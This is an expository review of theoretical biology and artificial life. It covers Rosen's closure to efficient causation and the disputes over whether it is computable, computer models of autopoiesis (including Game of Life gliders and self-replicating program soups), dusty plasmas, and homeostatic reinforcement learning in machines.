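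| Input a | Metabolism multiplies by | Product b | Repair requires | Values of k that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 11 | 11k = 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 10k = 2 | 5 and 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3k = 3 | 1, 5 and 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 8k = 5 | None |

When the product is 11, the condition holds. The metabolism that multiplies by 7 has exactly one repair map, k = 5, because 11 × 5 is 55, which counts as 7. The condition also holds for every other metabolism, since the only k that restores multiplication by c is 11c. When the product is 10 or 3, several repair maps would restore the metabolism, so the metabolism doesn't determine its own repair. When the product is 8, no repair map would restore it.

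This example disproves Landauer and Bellman's 2002 claim that Rosen's mathematics was wrong and that the inverse he needed couldn't exist. It also shows that a system can satisfy Rosen's equations and be trivial to compute, since anyone could check the whole example by hand.

Letelier and colleagues also try a small chemical network:

s + t → st  
s + u → su  
st + u → stu

The three products must also serve as the catalysts, so there are 27 ways to assign them to the three reactions. Letelier and colleagues exclude assignments in which a molecule catalyses a reaction that makes it or uses it up, because they want the circularity to belong to the whole network. They also exclude one assignment in which stu would have no role. Three assignments remain, so the metabolism doesn't determine a single repair map and the network doesn't meet Rosen's condition.

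This result is odd because the network makes all its own catalysts in each of the three versions, which is what closure to efficient causation was supposed to mean. Rosen asked for more because nothing outside an organism specifies the replacements, so the connections in the network must specify them. But in a real network, the shapes of the molecules determine which reactions they catalyse, so it isn't clear why it should matter that a different assignment of catalysts to reactions would also have worked mathematically.

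### What Rosen claimed to prove

Rosen concluded that a system closed to efficient causation has models that no Turing machine can simulate. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can calculate anything an ordinary computer can.

Rosen was claiming a limit on simulation itself, which is much stronger than claiming that a simulated organism isn't an organism. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but nobody concludes from this that storms can't be computed. Someone could likewise accept that a computer might predict everything a cell does and still deny that the computer contains a cell.

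As Mossio and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A Turing machine simulates a function only if, for every input the function accepts, it halts after a finite number of steps with the right output.
2. If a Turing machine can simulate a system, the system is *fractionable*, which means that each role an element plays corresponds to a physically separate state.
3. In a closed system, the same element plays several roles. For instance, f makes b and is also what Φ makes.
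4. If we separate these roles, we have to keep adding elements to account for the ones we have, without end.
5. A machine would never finish working through this series, so it can't simulate the system.

### The dispute over the proof

Chu and Ho argued in 2006 and 2007 that Rosen's proof was flawed. A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied that their conclusions were wrong and irrelevant. Rubin and colleagues, who side with Louie, say that the dispute is largely about what the terms in the proof mean, and that several apparent refutations replace Rosen's definitions with looser ones.

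*A Living System Must Have Noncomputable Models*, the title of one of Louie's replies, allows the same system to have computable models too. If that is all Rosen meant, a successful simulation of a cell would not refute him, because another model of the cell might still be noncomputable. But a defender of Rosen would have to produce that model and explain what it captures about the cell that the computable ones miss.

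Mossio and colleagues take Rosen to mean that *no* model of closure is computable. They object to the last step of the argument, from an endless series to the impossibility of simulation. They rewrite the model in the λ-calculus, a formal language with the same power as Turing machines, in which one expression can serve as a function, an input or an output. Writing fA for "f applied to A", and letting the product B do the work of replication, they get:

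fA = B  
ΦB = f  
Bf = Φ

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives f = ((fA)f)(fA). Here f appears on both sides. The standard way to solve such equations in the λ-calculus is to use the fixed-point operator Y, which satisfies YG = G(YG) for any expression G. If G is the rule that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA), then f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. Mossio and colleagues compare the result to a program f that writes a program B, which writes a program Φ, which writes f.

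They present this as proof that a solution exists, not as a model of a cell. The solution is strange because a computer would have to compute fA before it could compute f, but computing fA requires f, so it would never finish. Mossio and colleagues accept that closure can produce computations that never halt, but they deny that this makes it uncomputable. The general theory of computation has to include programs that run forever on some inputs, because without them there could be no universal machine that runs all the others.

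Other defenders of Rosen, including Chemero and Turvey, argued that models of closure are not computable because they are *impredicative*, meaning that they define a thing by reference to a collection that contains it. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are only recursive, and that even impredicative definitions can be computable, as they are in the formal language System F. Chemero and Turvey later accepted that impredicativity and non-computability are not necessarily connected.

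In *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, Korbak (2023) criticizes the earlier assumption that we can model living systems without regard to time or to what they are made of. Enactive theorists sometimes rely on Rosen's argument, but they can't accept this assumption because precariousness involves both time and materials.

In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) regard it as uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts, though they think people have misunderstood how Rosen's logic achieves closure. Rosen's corollary that an organism can't have simulable models is contested. In *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues report running a simple (M,R)-system on a computer.

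### The 2026 restatement

Rubin and colleagues' genealogy of organizational closure, published in August 2026, gives the latest version of Rosen's claim. They hold that he was right if and only if a computation has to halt, and that this requirement makes the λ-calculus model uncomputable. They also think the model's equations misrepresent Rosen's scheme, and they call their conclusions provisional.

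Their argument relies on the halting problem, Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They argue that showing a system has achieved closure would require checking that all its causal loops close in a finite time, which amounts to checking whether a program halts. They infer that life is a process that never halts, and that a computer simulation can only be a finite piece of it.

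Although the halting problem rules out a method that works for *every* program, we can often settle particular cases. We can check in a minute that the imaginary cell with a membrane, an enzyme and a template is closed. The clock example also meets Rosen's condition, and every calculation in it halts.

Running without end is also not unique to organisms. The Moon's orbit has no final output, yet astronomers can calculate where the Moon will be on a given date, and the calculation ends. A simulation of a cell could likewise report the cell's state at a chosen time and stop.

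Rosen's distinction between a *model* and a *simulation* is more persuasive. In his sense, a model must have efficient causes arranged like those of the system it represents. A Turing machine's only efficient cause is the head that reads and writes the tape, and the machine does not produce its own head. When a programmer simulates an enzyme, the enzyme becomes data for the head to work on, so an efficient cause becomes a material one. Mossio and colleagues agree that life is not computable in this sense.

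However, this doesn't limit what a computer could predict about an organism. It is much closer to the weaker claim that a simulation isn't an organism. It also agrees with the organizational account, under which a program doesn't maintain itself if it plays no part in making its hardware.

Rubin and colleagues themselves separate three things that people mean by "non-computable":

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
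- No finite set of axioms can capture everything that is true of the system.
- Treating the system purely as a processor of symbols doesn't explain it.

Rubin and colleagues attribute the claims about algorithms and axioms to Rosen, and the claim about explanation mainly to Maturana, Varela and the enactive theorists. The claim about explanation could be true even if a computer predicted an organism's behaviour perfectly. Rubin and colleagues' own thesis is closest to this claim. They accept that computers can simulate aspects of living things, but deny that an algorithm can fully describe how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence.

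### Fabrication and assembly

The (M,R)-system also has a biological problem, because its replication map takes the metabolism f as its input. Mossio and colleagues suggest reading f as including the enzymes and Φ as the nucleic acids, such as DNA. On this reading, the cell makes nucleic acids out of enzymes. Enzymes help to make nucleic acids but aren't the ingredients, so Mossio and colleagues call this part of the model quite implausible.

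The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's (F,A)-system, which *A Matter of Time* takes as its starting point, instead describes the cell in terms of fabrication (F) and assembly (A). To make an enzyme, a ribosome joins amino acids into a chain (fabrication), which must then fold and may also have to combine with other chains (assembly). These steps belong to the loop that Jaeger described, in which folding depends on conditions that other folded proteins maintain. The loop replaces a backward step in a mathematical argument with processes that biochemists can study.

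The (F,A)-system is closed to efficient causation but open to *formal* causation. A formal cause is a pattern or template that specifies what gets made. For example, a bacterium can pick up a gene from another bacterium and use ribosomes it made itself to produce an enzyme it has never made before. The gene's sequence is a formal cause that came from outside. A system closed to efficient causation can therefore acquire new parts without anything outside it building them.

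López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) add time to the (F,A)-system, which removes one of the assumptions Korbak criticizes. *A Matter of Time*, a later work, lets constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. It also warns that a diagram of closure doesn't show that any particular material system realizes that closure, and that only experiments can establish this.

Rosen considered protein folding a prime example of closure. Rubin and colleagues go further and argue that the mutual dependence between folding and the cell makes folding non-algorithmic. They don't see AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample, because it makes statistical approximations based on structures that people had already determined by experiment.

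A program's need for experimental data is weak evidence that folding is uncomputable, because other possible programs might not need such data. Folding also doesn't always require a cell, since some small proteins, such as ribonuclease, refold by themselves in a test tube.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue for a different limit on computers in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Rosen asked whether a computer could simulate an organism, whereas they ask whether an algorithm could do what organisms do. They focus on *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles an agent meets in pursuing its goals.

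Roli and colleagues take the uses of an object as their general example. A mug is for drinking from, but it can also hold pens, trap a spider or stop papers from blowing away. Nobody could list all its uses beforehand, because they depend on what someone wants and what else is within reach. Roli and colleagues infer that an algorithm can't deal with such uses, even if it controls a robot. They conclude that only organisms can exploit new affordances, and that AI research based on algorithms therefore can't achieve true general intelligence.

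Plausibly, nobody can list all the uses of a mug, but an algorithm doesn't need a list. A short program can produce prime numbers forever without anyone having listed them, and a language model can suggest uses for a mug and a piece of string that no programmer thought of. To show that algorithms can't find new uses, Roli and colleagues need the stronger premise that no procedure could generate them.

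They also discuss a number riddle that looks like algebra. The easy solution is to count the closed loops in the printed digits, so an 8 is worth two and a 6 is worth one. They think that solving it requires a shift of perspective, from arithmetic to the shapes on the page, and that algorithms can't make such shifts. Language models can now solve such riddles, although the well-known ones may have been in their training data.

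Roli and colleagues make a better argument in their account of goals. They say that a system must want something to have a goal and must have needs to want something, and they trace needs to organizational closure. A language model can suggest trapping the spider under the mug without being bothered by spiders, even if it could list every use for the mug that a person could. But this argument depends on the model's lack of closure rather than on any limit to what algorithms can do.

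### Autonomy and undecidability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to prove that autonomy implies undecidability. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case, as with the halting problem. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- It has internal states that don't depend only on what is happening around it.
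- Its own internal logic helps to generate its actions.
- It can read from its environment and write to it.

Azadi argues that any such agent that can achieve arbitrary goals must be able to carry out every computation a Turing machine can. The proof uses the environment as the machine's tape. The agent reads a symbol, changes its internal state, writes a new symbol and moves along the tape. Its goal is to reach the state in which the machine would accept its input. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a Turing machine will reach that state, or therefore whether the agent will achieve its goal.

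This is almost the reverse of Rosen's claim. Azadi's agent is itself a computational system, so another computer could simulate it step by step, but observers have no general shortcut for predicting what it will do. Azadi calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no way of finding out what it will do is significantly more efficient than running it.

The proof relies heavily on arbitrary goals. A thermostat that stores yesterday's temperatures and sometimes acts on them seems to meet all three conditions, but it can't simulate every Turing machine. A bacterium doesn't pursue arbitrary goals, so the theorem doesn't establish anything about bacteria.

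Azadi also says that undecidability is a principled way to distinguish autonomous systems from non-autonomous ones. But a laptop with unlimited storage could carry out any computation, so there would be undecidable questions about its behaviour too. Either the laptop is autonomous, which an organizational theorist would deny, or undecidability isn't enough to make a system autonomous.

Azadi also builds unpredictability into the definition of operational closure. One of the conditions is that no algorithm can predict the system's behaviour both accurately and more efficiently than direct simulation. By this definition, a cell that made all its own parts would still not be closed if such an algorithm existed for it.

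## Computer models of self-production

Rosen's equations leave out where a system's parts are and how quickly they wear out. A computer model of self-production has to specify both, and running it shows whether the parts can maintain one another. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) built such a model to illustrate their theory with a system simpler than any living cell.

### A membrane that repairs itself

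The model is a grid. At the start, one or more positions hold a catalyst and all the others hold substrate, the raw material. A third kind of particle, the link, appears only when a catalyst makes one. The program applies these rules at every time step:

- *Motion*: Particles move at random to neighbouring positions. Substrate moves only into empty positions, while free links and catalysts are heavier and can push substrate aside or swap places with it.
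- *Production*: If two particles of substrate lie side by side next to a catalyst, they combine into one link and leave a position empty. Each catalyst makes at most one link per step and isn't used up.
- *Bonding*: A link can bond to two others, provided that the bonds don't meet at less than 90 degrees. Links therefore form chains without branches. Once bonded, they stop moving.
- *Passage*: Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links can't.
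- *Decay*: Every link, free or bonded, has the same small probability of disintegrating at each step. The program then tries to bond any loose ends nearby.

Sometimes a chain of links closes into a ring around a catalyst, forming a membrane. Substrate drifts in, and the catalyst turns it into links, which can't get out. When a link in the membrane decays, a free link from inside may drift into the gap and bond to the loose ends, closing the ring again.

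A ring needs about ten links to have any space inside it, and Varela and colleagues report that no structure is viable unless the probability of decay is below about 0.01 per step. At that rate, a ring of ten loses a link about once every ten steps, and a ring of twenty about once every five. Repair doesn't speed up as the ring grows, because it depends on substrate and links happening to move to the right places, so decay limits how large a membrane can be.

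Varela and colleagues also give a six-step test for autopoiesis. To pass, a thing must have a boundary whose parts form it by interacting with one another, and processes inside the thing must produce those parts. The last step requires that such processes also produce all the other parts, except permanent ones that are necessary for producing others. Without this exception, the model would fail the test, because nothing in it makes a catalyst.

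The exception prevents the model from having closure of constraints. The catalyst maintains the membrane but never wears out, so the membrane only has to keep it in place. But the imaginary cell with a membrane, an enzyme and a template had to keep replacing its enzyme. The blog post *keywords spatial, autopoiesis* (2002) quotes Barry McMullin, who rebuilt the 1974 model, doubting that even this model was properly autopoietic. He wondered whether autopoiesis might be harder to achieve than collective autocatalysis, in which molecules help to make one another.

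### The missing rule

When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model, they found that its autopoietic behaviour depended critically on a rule that the 1974 paper didn't mention. They recovered the rule, which they call chain-based bond inhibition, from unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

Under the published rules, free links bond as soon as they meet in a suitable position, and bonded links can't move. Links inside the membrane would therefore tend to get stuck in short chains, leaving few to drift towards a gap. A rule that stops links from bonding near an existing chain would keep more of them free to repair gaps.

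With the rule restored, McMullin and Varela observed membranes that formed spontaneously and persisted. So the 1974 result holds up, but it depends on more specific rules than readers of the original paper could have known.

### Gliders as self-producing networks

Randall Beer has studied an even simpler case, the glider in the Game of Life. An off square switches on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on square stays on if two or three of them are. A glider consists of five squares that are on. After four steps, the same shape reappears one square further along a diagonal.

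Beer began to analyse the glider in autopoietic terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He treats the rule as the physics of the grid. Each application of the rule to a square and its neighbours is a process that switches the central square on, switches it off or leaves it unchanged. The result helps to determine which processes happen around that square at the next step. Over the life of a glider, these dependencies form a closed network.

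Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, present the whole network for a glider that may have other things around it. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links between them. A glider has sixteen configurations, since it has two shapes, each with a mirror image, and can point in four directions. Each configuration includes five on squares and seventeen off squares, and the network has 22 processes for each configuration. Thirty-two processes lie outside the closed part of the network because they don't enable any others. They involve squares the glider leaves behind, which Beer and colleagues call waste.

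They then work out which surroundings a glider can survive. They consider the glider and the two layers of squares around it, 78 squares in all. The outer layer matters because it helps determine the state of the squares that the glider moves into. Of the 2⁷⁸ ways to fill these squares, about 144 quadrillion have a glider in the middle. The glider survives the next step in about 183 trillion of those, or roughly one in 800. Some disturbances that it survives change its direction.

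This gives an exact limit of viability that follows from the glider's own organization, whereas in most models of a cell the researcher decides when the cell has died, for example by choosing a minimum concentration of some chemical. Beer and colleagues believe they are the first to derive such a limit for a self-producing individual. They admit the limit still depends partly on the observer, because they count any disruption as death. It would be different if they allowed a glider to fall apart and immediately re-form.

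The result also shows that a system can have limits of viability without detecting them. The outer layer of squares can determine whether the glider survives, but the glider doesn't respond to those squares. Di Paolo's adaptive cell, by contrast, acts on signs that it is nearing its limits.

Gliders can form without a designer placing them on the grid. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), Beer starts with random grids in which each square is on with probability p. The expected number of gliders per square is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷, which is highest when p is 5/22. Even then, a grid of 100 by 100 squares has only about one glider at the start, and almost all of these initial gliders vanish at the next step. But the rule creates new ones, and over a wide range of starting densities their number peaks after about 60 steps. It then declines over several thousand steps, usually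 to zero.

The glider's network is closed in a weaker sense than Montévil and Mossio's. They require constraints that steer a process without being changed by it. In the Game of Life, every process takes a single step, and the squares that trigger it may all have changed by the end of that step. Processes enable other processes, as in the water cycle, but it is hard to find a part of the glider that acts as a constraint, the way an enzyme does.

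### Programs that copy themselves

For Varela and colleagues, self-production comes before reproduction, but other researchers start with reproduction. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tests whether self-copying programs would arise from random code.

Their "soup" contains 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs, each 64 bytes long. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions in their very simple language. The instructions move two pointers, change or copy a byte, and make loops. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one 128-byte program, and separates them again. A program can overwrite itself and its partner, so both may change. The computer doesn't score the programs or reward them for copying.

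A self-replicator writes a copy of itself over its partner, and its copies can go on to take over the soup. To detect a takeover, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use *high-order entropy*, which for a string of n bytes is

H − K/n

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes, a measure of how varied they are, and K is the length of the shortest program that would produce the string. No algorithm can compute K in general, so they use the string's compressed size instead. Random bytes hardly compress, so the two terms nearly cancel. If every program in the soup were the same string of 64 different bytes, H would be 6 bits and the soup would compress to almost nothing, so the measure would be close to 6.

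Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The share was about the same without random mutation. In another 1,000 runs of only 128 epochs, long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, they took over just three times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

Members of the same Google team revised this conclusion in July 2026. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test for whether an individual program replicates itself, which let them separate the first appearance of a replicator from its spread. They compared how many programs a computer has to test, on average, before it finds one:

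| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Drawing random strings, with every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Drawing strings in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but counting the value 64 among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart. Random search is therefore faster than the soup if the researcher chooses the mixture of bytes well. Interaction matters more for the spread of replicators than for their appearance. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from combining previously copied pieces, replicators still appeared but didn't take over.

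Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although a replicator they wrote by hand often took over the soup.

Copying also differs from self-maintenance. A program in the soup doesn't repair itself, and if nothing overwrote or mutated it, it would last without doing anything. It doesn't reproduce in Saborido and colleagues' sense either, because it passes on only a pattern of bytes and no part of itself.

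### Continuous patterns

In Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life that Bert Chan described in 2019, each square has a value between 0 and 1. The value rises when a weighted average of the values around it is within a certain range and falls otherwise, so a pattern fades where it is too thin or too crowded. Some patterns, including a rounded one called an orbium, keep their shape as they travel.

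*Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* (Gaul, 2024) extends Beer's analysis towards patterns of this kind. Gaul starts with Larger than Life, a family of models in which squares are still on or off but have larger neighbourhoods, and then moves to continuous space. Gaul examines whether the ideas of a production process, a self-producing network and a range of survivable disturbances still apply. *Biological Organisation and Viability* also develops a theory of autopoiesis for both kinds of model.

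Beer and colleagues explain that the extension is difficult because a glider has a finite list of processes, while a continuous pattern has a continuum of them, and it isn't clear what should replace the network of links. As of 2024, they therefore couldn't derive the sort of exact limit for a Lenia pattern that they had derived for a glider.

Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, tried to detect closure statistically instead. They simulated an externally driven convection pattern, similar to Bénard cells, and compared it with a pattern in the Gray–Scott model, in which a chemical promotes its own production from a supply of raw material and also breaks down. They regard the Gray–Scott pattern, which can drift and divide, as self-maintaining.

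Their measure of closure barely distinguished the two when it compared how well a pattern's own past and its surroundings predict its future. Two other measures did, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted before the test. The researchers attribute this to summarizing each pattern with a single number, which tracked how active the pattern was and couldn't detect closure. They therefore don't claim to have measured a difference in closure, and they suggest trying a single orbium next.

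### What the programmer supplies

The models differ in how much they produce for themselves:

| Model | Produced inside | Supplied by the programmer | What decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1974 cell | Links, and the membrane they form | Catalyst, substrate and all the rules, including the one missing from the paper | Links, at a rate the programmer chooses; the catalyst never does |
| Glider | The next arrangement of on and off squares | The rule that updates every square | On squares, which switch off unless two or three neighbours are on |
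| Program soup | Copies of programs, and altered programs | The language, the pairing of programs and the space they occupy | Nothing by itself, though other programs and mutation can destroy a program |
| Lenia pattern | The values that make up the pattern at the next step | The neighbourhood and the rule for growth | Values, where the pattern is too thin or too crowded |

No model produces the rules it runs on. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about the program soup, which relies on a fixed software interpreter to carry out the programs' instructions. But a cell doesn't produce the laws of physics either, so this alone doesn't distinguish the models from organisms. A more important difference is that the rules of the 1974 model do some jobs that a cell's own parts do, such as keeping the catalyst working.

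### Closure in a computer's memory

Varela and colleagues thought the medium made no difference. They replaced physical space with a grid and molecules with particles that have a few simple properties. They held that the phenomenon was the same, a unity that maintains itself while its organization stays constant.

They have a point, because the stored catalyst affects whether the stored membrane lasts, so the dependences in the model are more than a way of describing the computer. If someone deletes the catalyst during a run, the membrane soon breaks up, but otherwise its repair can continue.

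But the computer's memory doesn't need the repairs. It can store an empty position as easily as a link, and links decay only because the program erases them at random. If the programmer sets the probability of decay to zero, the membrane lasts for the rest of the run without repairs. The enzymes in a living cell wear out, and a chemist can't prevent that by changing a number.

A glider is a better case for digital closure, because its squares switch off under the same rule that switches new ones on. Nobody could remove this decay without changing the rule for the whole grid. However, the glider doesn't have to obtain energy to keep going, because the hardware supplies it for every update.

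Whether these models contain a self-producing system therefore depends on the theory. The theory of autopoiesis concerns relations among processes, so a digital pattern might satisfy it. The organizational account starts from far-from-equilibrium systems, and the only such system here is the computer running the model.

Hinrichs and colleagues ran the program soup themselves and reach a similar conclusion about it, but their reason is weaker. They say the soup can't have physical closure because it runs on "equilibrium hardware", and they set its physical closure to zero by construction instead of measuring it. But a working processor isn't at equilibrium, since it draws current and gives off heat. A better reason is that the programs in the soup do nothing to keep the processor working.

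### Plasma as an alternative to software

Hinrichs and colleagues propose dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with grains of dust suspended in it, as a non-living system that meets the physical conditions for minimal autonomy. The grains pick up charge and would normally repel one another, but a steady flow of charged particles changes the forces between them. They then attract one another at intermediate distances and can form strings and helices, which channel the flow that holds them together.

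When the flow stops, the structures disperse immediately. Hinrichs and colleagues consider this decisive because the plasma, unlike a simulation of it, can't be paused and continued later. They don't claim that the plasma is alive, and they note that it has nothing like genes to pass on.

The plasma has the precariousness that the computer models lack, but its closure is much more doubtful. Hinrichs and colleagues describe one constraint, the arrangement of the dust, and one process, the flow that maintains it. Closure of constraints needs at least two constraints, so the plasma seems closer to a candle flame than to a cell. Hinrichs and colleagues say that plasmas satisfy all their conditions, including closure, but they report no measurement of closure in a plasma.

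Laboratory plasmas also depend on a voltage and a flow of gas from outside. Hinrichs and colleagues accept that these plasmas therefore fail Rosen's condition of closure to efficient causation. In this respect they resemble Bickhard's pumped chemical bath. Plasmas in space might confine themselves, but nobody has shown that they do.

A system built from matter can therefore break down, but its parts won't necessarily maintain one another. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, which grew out of work on the program soup, examines what self-replicators would need in order to emerge under real physics, where researchers can't choose convenient rules.

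In 1974, Varela and colleagues suggested a more promising material system, a liposome (a tiny bubble with a fatty membrane) whose membrane and internal chemical reactions would depend on each other. The reactions would produce the membrane's molecules but could happen only at the concentrations the membrane maintained. If the reactions needed catalysts, the liposome would also have to make them to have the closure that the grid model lacks.

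## Machines built with homeostatic needs

Engineers can make a machine regulate its internal state even if they can't make it rebuild itself. Homeostasis is an organism's regulation of internal states, such as temperature and blood sugar, within a range that keeps it alive. Engineers have copied this kind of regulation since the 1940s, and some hope it will give machines needs of their own.

### Stability rules in early machines

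Ashby built the homeostat in the late 1940s from four connected units. Each had a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current it sent to the others. If a magnet swung too far from center, a switch gave that unit new electrical settings at random, and the switching continued until the magnets settled. Even after someone reversed a connection, the machine could usually find settings that restored its balance.

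In 2000 Di Paolo used a similar rule in a simulated robot. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) describes his study as a minimal replication of a 1962 experiment by Taylor, in which a person learned to move around while wearing goggles that reversed left and right.

Di Paolo's robot steered towards lights using two sensors and a neural network in which every unit was connected to every other. A unit's connections changed only when its activity went outside certain bounds. Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to find networks that steered the robot to the lights and kept their units' activity within those bounds.

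He then swapped the two sensors. At first the robot moved away from the lights, which pushed the activity of some units out of bounds. Their connections changed until the activity settled, and by then the robot was approaching lights again, although the algorithm had never tested the networks with swapped sensors. *Applying homeostatic neural controller to multi-legged robot and adaptivity to novel disruptions* (2015) extends this kind of controller from wheeled robots to legged ones.

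The robot recovered because the evolutionary algorithm had linked two separate things, stable activity and reaching lights. The light did not help keep the robot in existence. Man, Damasio and Neven (*Need is All You Need*, 2022) complain that earlier systems of this sort regulated "arbitrary values that were labeled 'homeostatic'", and that regulating them poorly did not impair how the system itself worked.

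### Reward as the reduction of drive

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A designer usually decides what counts as reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead derives reward from the state of an animal's body.

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the levels of the variables that the body regulates, and let h₁\*, h₂\* and so on be their set points, or ideal levels. The animal's *drive* is its distance from the set points:

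D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with deviation. If an outcome K, such as a meal, changes the levels from H to H + K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal's set points are 10 units of food and 10 of water, and it has 6 of food and 7 of water. With n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is √(4⁴ + 3⁴), or 18.36. It then eats one unit of food at a time and drinks nothing.

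| Unit of food eaten | Food level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 12.73 | 5.63 |
| Second | 8 | 9.85 | 2.88 |
| Third | 9 | 9.06 | 0.79 |
| Fourth | 10 | 9.00 | 0.06 |
| Fifth | 11 | 9.06 | −0.06 |

Each unit of food is worth less than the one before, and the fifth is a punishment because it takes the animal past its set point. After the fourth unit of food, one unit of water would be worth 5. The needs also compete, so if the animal had begun 6 units short of water instead of 3, its first unit of food would have been worth only 2.29. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit this pattern, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

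The theory also requires the animal to discount later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards and punishments along the way cancel out. An animal whose drive goes from 18.36 to 9 collects a total reward of 9.36, whether it eats at once or nearly starves first. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also minimizes discounted deviations.

An animal can therefore learn to act before a deviation occurs. In one experiment, animals received alcohol every day after a warning signal, and the alcohol lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, and when the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent rewarded only for reducing drive learned the same anticipatory response.

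Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared ways of defining reward for artificial agents and found that defining it as the difference in drive worked best. Their agents learned adaptive behaviour from low-level motor control, with homeostasis as the only objective. In a 2024 paper in *Neural Networks*, the same group described integrated behaviours that emerged from optimizing homeostasis directly. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the approach as a general framework for describing biological agents.

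These results show that a few set points can organize a good deal of behaviour without a separate reward for each useful action, but not that the agent needs the things it seeks.

### A network that changes its own learning rate

In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed combining homeostasis with soft robotics, the building of robots from flexible materials. Damasio holds that feelings are the mental expression of how well the body is doing. He and Man suggested that a machine with a process resembling homeostasis could have something like feelings to motivate and evaluate its behaviour, which might help it adapt when the world changes. A soft body is useful because it is easy to damage and can register pressure or damage over its whole surface.

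Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software. They trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits and made the digits affect its learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. Every so often, for instance after each hundred images, the program made a choice in three steps:

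1. It took the network's label for the current digit and worked out what the new learning rate would be.
2. It retrained a copy of the network on recent images at the new rate and another copy at the old rate.
3. It adopted the new rate if the first copy was more accurate.

To make the environment unstable, the researchers occasionally swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that a picture of a zero might now count as a nine.

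A network with a constant learning rate did best when there were no swaps, and the homeostatic network was only slightly behind it up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every hundred images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance while the homeostatic one kept learning. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, performed erratically. When the researchers alternated stable periods with periods of frequent swaps, the homeostatic network raised its learning rate during the frequent swaps but was slow to lower it afterwards.

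Man and colleagues say that the network has "skin in the game", because misreading a digit could lead it to mispredict the digit's effect. But in their published pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the label the network gives the digit, even if that label is wrong. If it reads a 3 as an 8, the rate goes up, as it predicted. So the digits do little except determine whether the program tries a higher or a lower rate. A program that tried both at regular intervals and kept the better one might do just as well, but they didn't test one. They acknowledge that they used only two sets of simple images and didn't compare the method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate.

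The experiment addresses part of their complaint about earlier work, since the network's choices affect how well it can learn and therefore choose later. But a bad learning rate only makes the network inaccurate. Its weights stay in memory without any activity of its own to keep them there.

### Whether a set point is a need

The fact that designers chose the set points in all these machines doesn't settle whether those set points are only the designers' targets, as one might object. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution fixes animals' set points, and that doesn't make an animal's need for warmth any less its own.

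The consequences of missing the set point matter more. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an animal whose temperature goes beyond 45°C can never return to its set point. They also simulated 100,000 agents that each started 30 units from their set point, and none got more than 61 units away. They take this to show how an animal could learn to avoid dangerous states without first experiencing them, but the simulation contained no dangerous states. An agent 61 units from its set point had a high drive but was otherwise unimpaired.

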